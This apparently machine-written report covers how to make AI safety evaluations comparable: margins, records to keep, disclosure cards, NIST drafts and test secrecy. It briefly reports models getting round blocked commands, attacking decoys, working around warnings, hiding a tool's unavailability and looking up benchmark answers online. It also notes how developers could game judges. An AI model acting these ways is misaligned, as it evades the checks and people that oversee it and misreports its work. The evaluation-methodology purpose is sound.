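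"Margin of error" could be read loosely or strictly here. Suppose the new model scores 31% and the reference 30%, on 500 questions each. On the loose reading, the new model qualifies because the one-point rise is well within the sampling error. But the data are also compatible with a rise of up to 5.8 points (the upper end of the 90% interval), and this reading would reward companies for using small, noisy benchmarks. The strict reading is an equivalence-style test, in which the upper end of the interval would have to stay below a small limit set in advance. This fits much better with the Code's instruction to signatories to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", though the Code doesn't give a figure for the limit.

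A relative claim also depends on the quality of its reference model. A model can serve as a reference if it has been through the full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared, provided the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. If a reference later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

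## What to record so that a later campaign can be compared

The two sets of scores for gpt-5.1-thinking could not be reconciled because OpenAI published neither prompt counts nor individual labels. Most of the checks in the earlier sections depend on material that the first team has to save when it runs the test, usually before it knows that anyone will repeat it.

### The record list

| Item | What to save | What a later team can do with it |
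|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact snapshot name, host, and time of each run | Confirm that both campaigns tested the same version |
| Weights or serving version | Open model: file checksums, precision, serving software, processor type. Hosted model: log-probabilities or answers for a few fixed prompts | Detect a change behind an unchanged name |
| Prompts | An ID for each prompt and the full text that the model received | Pair the results and spot altered prompts |
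| Sampling settings | Temperature, other sampling limits, seeds and reasoning level, including defaults | Repeat the runs |
| Token limits | The limit, whether it covers hidden reasoning, and why each response ended | Find responses that the harness cut off |
| Harness | Code commit, local edits and package versions | Rerun the old code or find the line that changed |
| Judge | Exact version, instructions, settings and threshold | Relabel old responses and check for drift |
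| Responses and labels | Every response, with the judge's full output and label | Run McNemar's test, estimate the variances and rescore |
| Unanswered runs | Errors, empty responses and responses the judge wouldn't grade | Calculate both unsafe rates on the same basis |
| Baseline runs | All of the above for each baseline model | Normalise, and check for parallel shifts |
| Margin | The equivalence margin and planned test, with a date | Show that nobody chose them to fit the result |

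The prompt entry should contain the text that the model received, because a template and a list of settings can both be correct when the prompt is not. Saving the final prompts would have exposed the bug in *SafetyRepro* that cut the end off long prompts. Run times also hinted at the bug. After Li and colleagues fixed it, the average time per configuration rose from about 180 seconds to 430 because the model was now processing the whole prompt.

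Saved responses also make some bugs much easier to fix. Because of another bug, the same harness searched only the first 64 to 96 characters of a response for yes/no and safe/unsafe verdicts. A team that has the full responses can correct this by rescoring them, but must do new runs to correct the truncated prompts.

### What to keep first

Storage is rarely the problem. Four runs of 300 prompts, at 2,000 characters per response, come to about 2.4 megabytes. Teams are more often short of staff time or money for baseline runs, or have to delete material for confidentiality. A team that can't keep everything should give priority to what nobody can recreate later:

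1. **Prompts and raw responses, including failed runs.** The provider may withdraw the model, but a later team can still apply any judge to its old responses.
2. **The model's exact name, the date, the sampling settings and the token limits.** These take a few lines, and without them nobody knows what produced the responses.
3. **Labels, with the judge's version and instructions.** A later team can relabel the responses, but it needs the original labels to tell whether the judge has changed.
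4. **Baseline responses.** These matter most for a hosted baseline. A team can run an open-weight baseline again, though only through whatever harness still works.
5. **The harness commit and serving details.** Raw responses already reveal many harness faults, but an exact repeat needs the code.
6. **The margin.** The second team can still set one before it sees its own scores, so a missing margin does the least harm.

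If a team must delete dangerous responses, it should at least keep a label for each prompt ID. Pairing such labels by prompt ID nearly halved the standard error in the earlier comparison of 10% with 12%.

If a team can release only totals, it should give counts as well as percentages. OpenAI did this when it simulated the use of GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra, on 50,319 internal coding tasks. Its monitor raised 42 serious flags for GPT-6 Sol and 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models' flags fell on different tasks, McNemar's test gives p = 0.03, and any overlap would make p smaller. Readers couldn't have run this test if they knew only that serious flags fell by 36%.

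### The GRID card

Li and colleagues propose a one-page disclosure template, the GRID card, for each pairing of a model with a benchmark. It has six fields, illustrated here with their results for Qwen 2.5 on BBQ:

- **Settings:** the prompt template, decoding, number of worked examples, scoring method and numerical precision, plus a hash of the weights.
- **Score:** the result under those settings.
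- **Nearby scores:** the range over a named set of other settings. Qwen's error rate ran from 14.0% to 66.9% over 48 settings, with a mean of 30.6%.
- **Stability of the verdict:** the share of pairs of settings that disagree on whether the model passes a limit. With a limit of 30% errors this was 49.6%, which means that 20 settings fell on one side of the limit and 28 on the other.
- **Stability of the ranking:** the average rank correlation between pairs of settings. A value of 1 means the models always come in the same order, and random orders average 0. The three models scored 0.14 on BBQ.
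- **Scope:** a list of what the team didn't vary, such as system prompts, moderation, API version and region.

The third field is the most informative and the easiest to abuse. Li and colleagues warn that a developer who chooses the neighbouring settings can game the card, for instance by picking ones under which its model does well. They suggest that someone other than the developer govern a version meant for regulators.

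The card also needs more fields before it can support a comparison between campaigns. It has no field for a judge model and its instructions, because the benchmarks in the study used fixed answers. It also lacks fields for unanswered runs, baseline runs, the date and the margin.

### NIST's drafts and shared formats

The main official guidance in the United States is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It still appears to be a draft, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still linking to that first version in July. The guidance is voluntary and is for technical staff who run evaluations. It covers choosing and running a benchmark, then analysing and reporting the results, with a focus on capabilities.

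Two newer NIST drafts deal with neighbouring subjects. According to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*, one proposes templates for describing models and datasets, which could help with the first rows of the record list. The other, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), belongs to a separate series and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

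Two teams can follow the same guidance on what to disclose and still produce incompatible files. Evaluation packages such as Inspect and lm-evaluation-harness can save individual responses, but in different formats, so a team comparing them has to convert one format into the other. A shared schema would specify the field names, units and permitted values.

In their May 2026 preprint, Li and colleagues promised to release files with the final version that would come close to the record a later campaign needs for comparison. The files would list the raw text, extracted label, correct answer and prompt ID for every response. A separate file would trace each prompt to a dataset version and row number, and a small test would rebuild some of the published averages from the released data.

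For safety scores, a workable format has one file for the campaign's settings and another with a row for each response. Each row's label should allow at least four values: safe, unsafe, ungraded and failed. Suppose 300 responses include 12 unsafe and 15 ungraded ones. The unsafe rate is 4.0% if the team counts ungraded responses as safe, 4.2% if it drops them and 9.0% if it counts them as unsafe. If the format allows only "safe" and "unsafe", readers can't tell which rule the team used.

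### The GPT-6 Astra change log

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and revised it on 9, 22 and 29 September. A dated change log at the top lists the revisions. Two of the 22 September revisions affect comparisons.

The first replaced Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because of "a misconfiguration". OpenAI doesn't identify the faulty setting. The card now shows only the corrected values, so readers who didn't save the original can't see how far the scores moved. They can compare Astra's corrected score on HealthBench's professional version, 64.7, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.5, but they have to assume that Sol's run didn't have the same fault. The International Network advises evaluators who refine a protocol between runs to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

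Readers can, however, check the length-adjustment step of the HealthBench calculation, because OpenAI publishes the unadjusted scores and average answer lengths. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters by which the average answer exceeds 2,000. Astra's unadjusted score was 68.2 and its answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its adjusted score is 68.2 − 1.47 × 1,185/500 = 64.7. Readers can also apply a different length penalty to every model in the table.

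The second revision concerns five alignment tests. OpenAI ran "slightly updated" versions of them for a new appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and left the original results in the main text. Another appendix, on an agent product called dots, added more scores on 29 September. The table shows four of the five tests at the highest reasoning setting.

| Unsafe behaviour | Main text | Later appendices |
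|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a blocked command | GPT-5.6 Sol 5%, Astra 0% | GPT-5.6 Sol 7.3%, Astra 0% |
| Attacking a decoy in a hacking test | GPT-5.6 Sol 55.4%, Astra 0% | GPT-5.6 Sol 59.6%, Astra 0% |
| Working around a warning | GPT-5.6 Sol 64%, Astra 19% | Astra 17.4% |
| Not admitting that the search tool is unavailable | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate about 10 times Astra's | GPT-5.6 Sol 77.8%, Astra 1.6% |

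Results are comparable only within a column, because OpenAI updated the tests between the two. Astra is far safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in both columns. The description of the decoy test also changed. The main-text figure covers cases where the model "mounted a substantial attack", while the appendix figure covers attempts, so the appendix figure may include weaker efforts that the main-text figure left out.

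In the last row, the ratio between the two models rose from about 10 to 49. If GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was near 78% both times, Astra's fell from about 8% to 1.6%. OpenAI doesn't state which version of the test produced the later ratio, so readers can't tell whether the test or something else caused the change.

Both models were run on both versions of the first two tests, so OpenAI in effect has a bridging run between the versions. But Astra's zeros can't be used to detect a shift towards leniency and are only weak evidence against a shift towards strictness, so GPT-5.6 Sol is the only informative baseline. Labels for each task, matched across the versions, would show whether Sol's extra failures came from new tasks or from tasks it had previously passed.

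The jailbreak table is easier to reuse because it has 95% intervals. GPT-5.6 Sol's unsafe rate on cybersecurity jailbreaks is 41.0%, with an interval of 35.9% to 46.1%, which implies about 360 prompts. A later team can use that prompt count to calculate a prediction interval for its own campaign.

### Openness and test security

Publishing the full record makes a campaign easier to reproduce, but it also makes the test easier to beat. When NIST read transcripts from the hacking benchmark Cybench, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online instead of solving the challenge, and one in which o3 had. These cases are a reason to hide answers, and also to keep transcripts, because NIST could not have found the lookups from the scores alone.

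Old test material may inflate scores even when a model can't search for answers. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit known software flaws, but at most 5.5% on an internal version with recently disclosed flaws. OpenAI believes exposure to the older flaws may have inflated the first score, although the newer tasks may also be harder.

To protect AILuminate, MLCommons keeps the benchmark's official prompts and the logic of its judge ensemble secret. If developers knew how the ensemble combined its judges' labels, they could train a model to word unsafe answers in ways that pass. But outsiders can't rescore anything, so when a model's grade changes between releases, only MLCommons can find out whether the judges caused it.

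**A public practice set** lets outsiders test their harness on prompts like the hidden ones. If MLCommons also released its labels for a set of practice responses, outsiders could measure how often their judge agrees with the official one. Developers can train on the practice prompts, but a gap between the practice and hidden scores would help reveal this. With 1,200 practice prompts, 12,000 hidden ones and an unsafe rate of 2%, the gap has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so only fairly heavy training on the practice set would be detectable.

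**Releasing the labels** without the text allows paired tests between campaigns. Each prompt needs a random ID, because anyone who guesses a prompt's wording can confirm it against an ordinary hash. A company that hosts the tested model can also log the prompts as they arrive. If the IDs followed the order of the requests, the company could match the labels to its own model's answers and would then have examples of what the judge lets through. Shuffling the IDs and delaying the release until the prompts have retired would reduce this risk. Even with the labels, readers can't tell whether a judge changed between campaigns.

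**A trusted third party** can hold the prompts, judge and responses, and swap judges on request. NIST has begun something similar for image analysis. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a closed environment in which NIST tests models on data that their developers haven't seen. Participation is voluntary, and the first phase accepts only a few outside models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. For safety tests, only this one of the three remedies allows the hidden responses to be rescored while the test is still in use. OpenAI already gives selected outsiders material that it considers too dangerous to publish, including its detailed scenarios for biological attacks.

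An easier step for any secret test is to publish a checksum of the prompts, judge instructions and combining rule at each release. The checksum reveals nothing useful about a large file, but if the organiser publishes the file after retiring the test, anyone can confirm that it is the one behind the old scores. Outsiders could then rescore the old responses, if someone had kept them.
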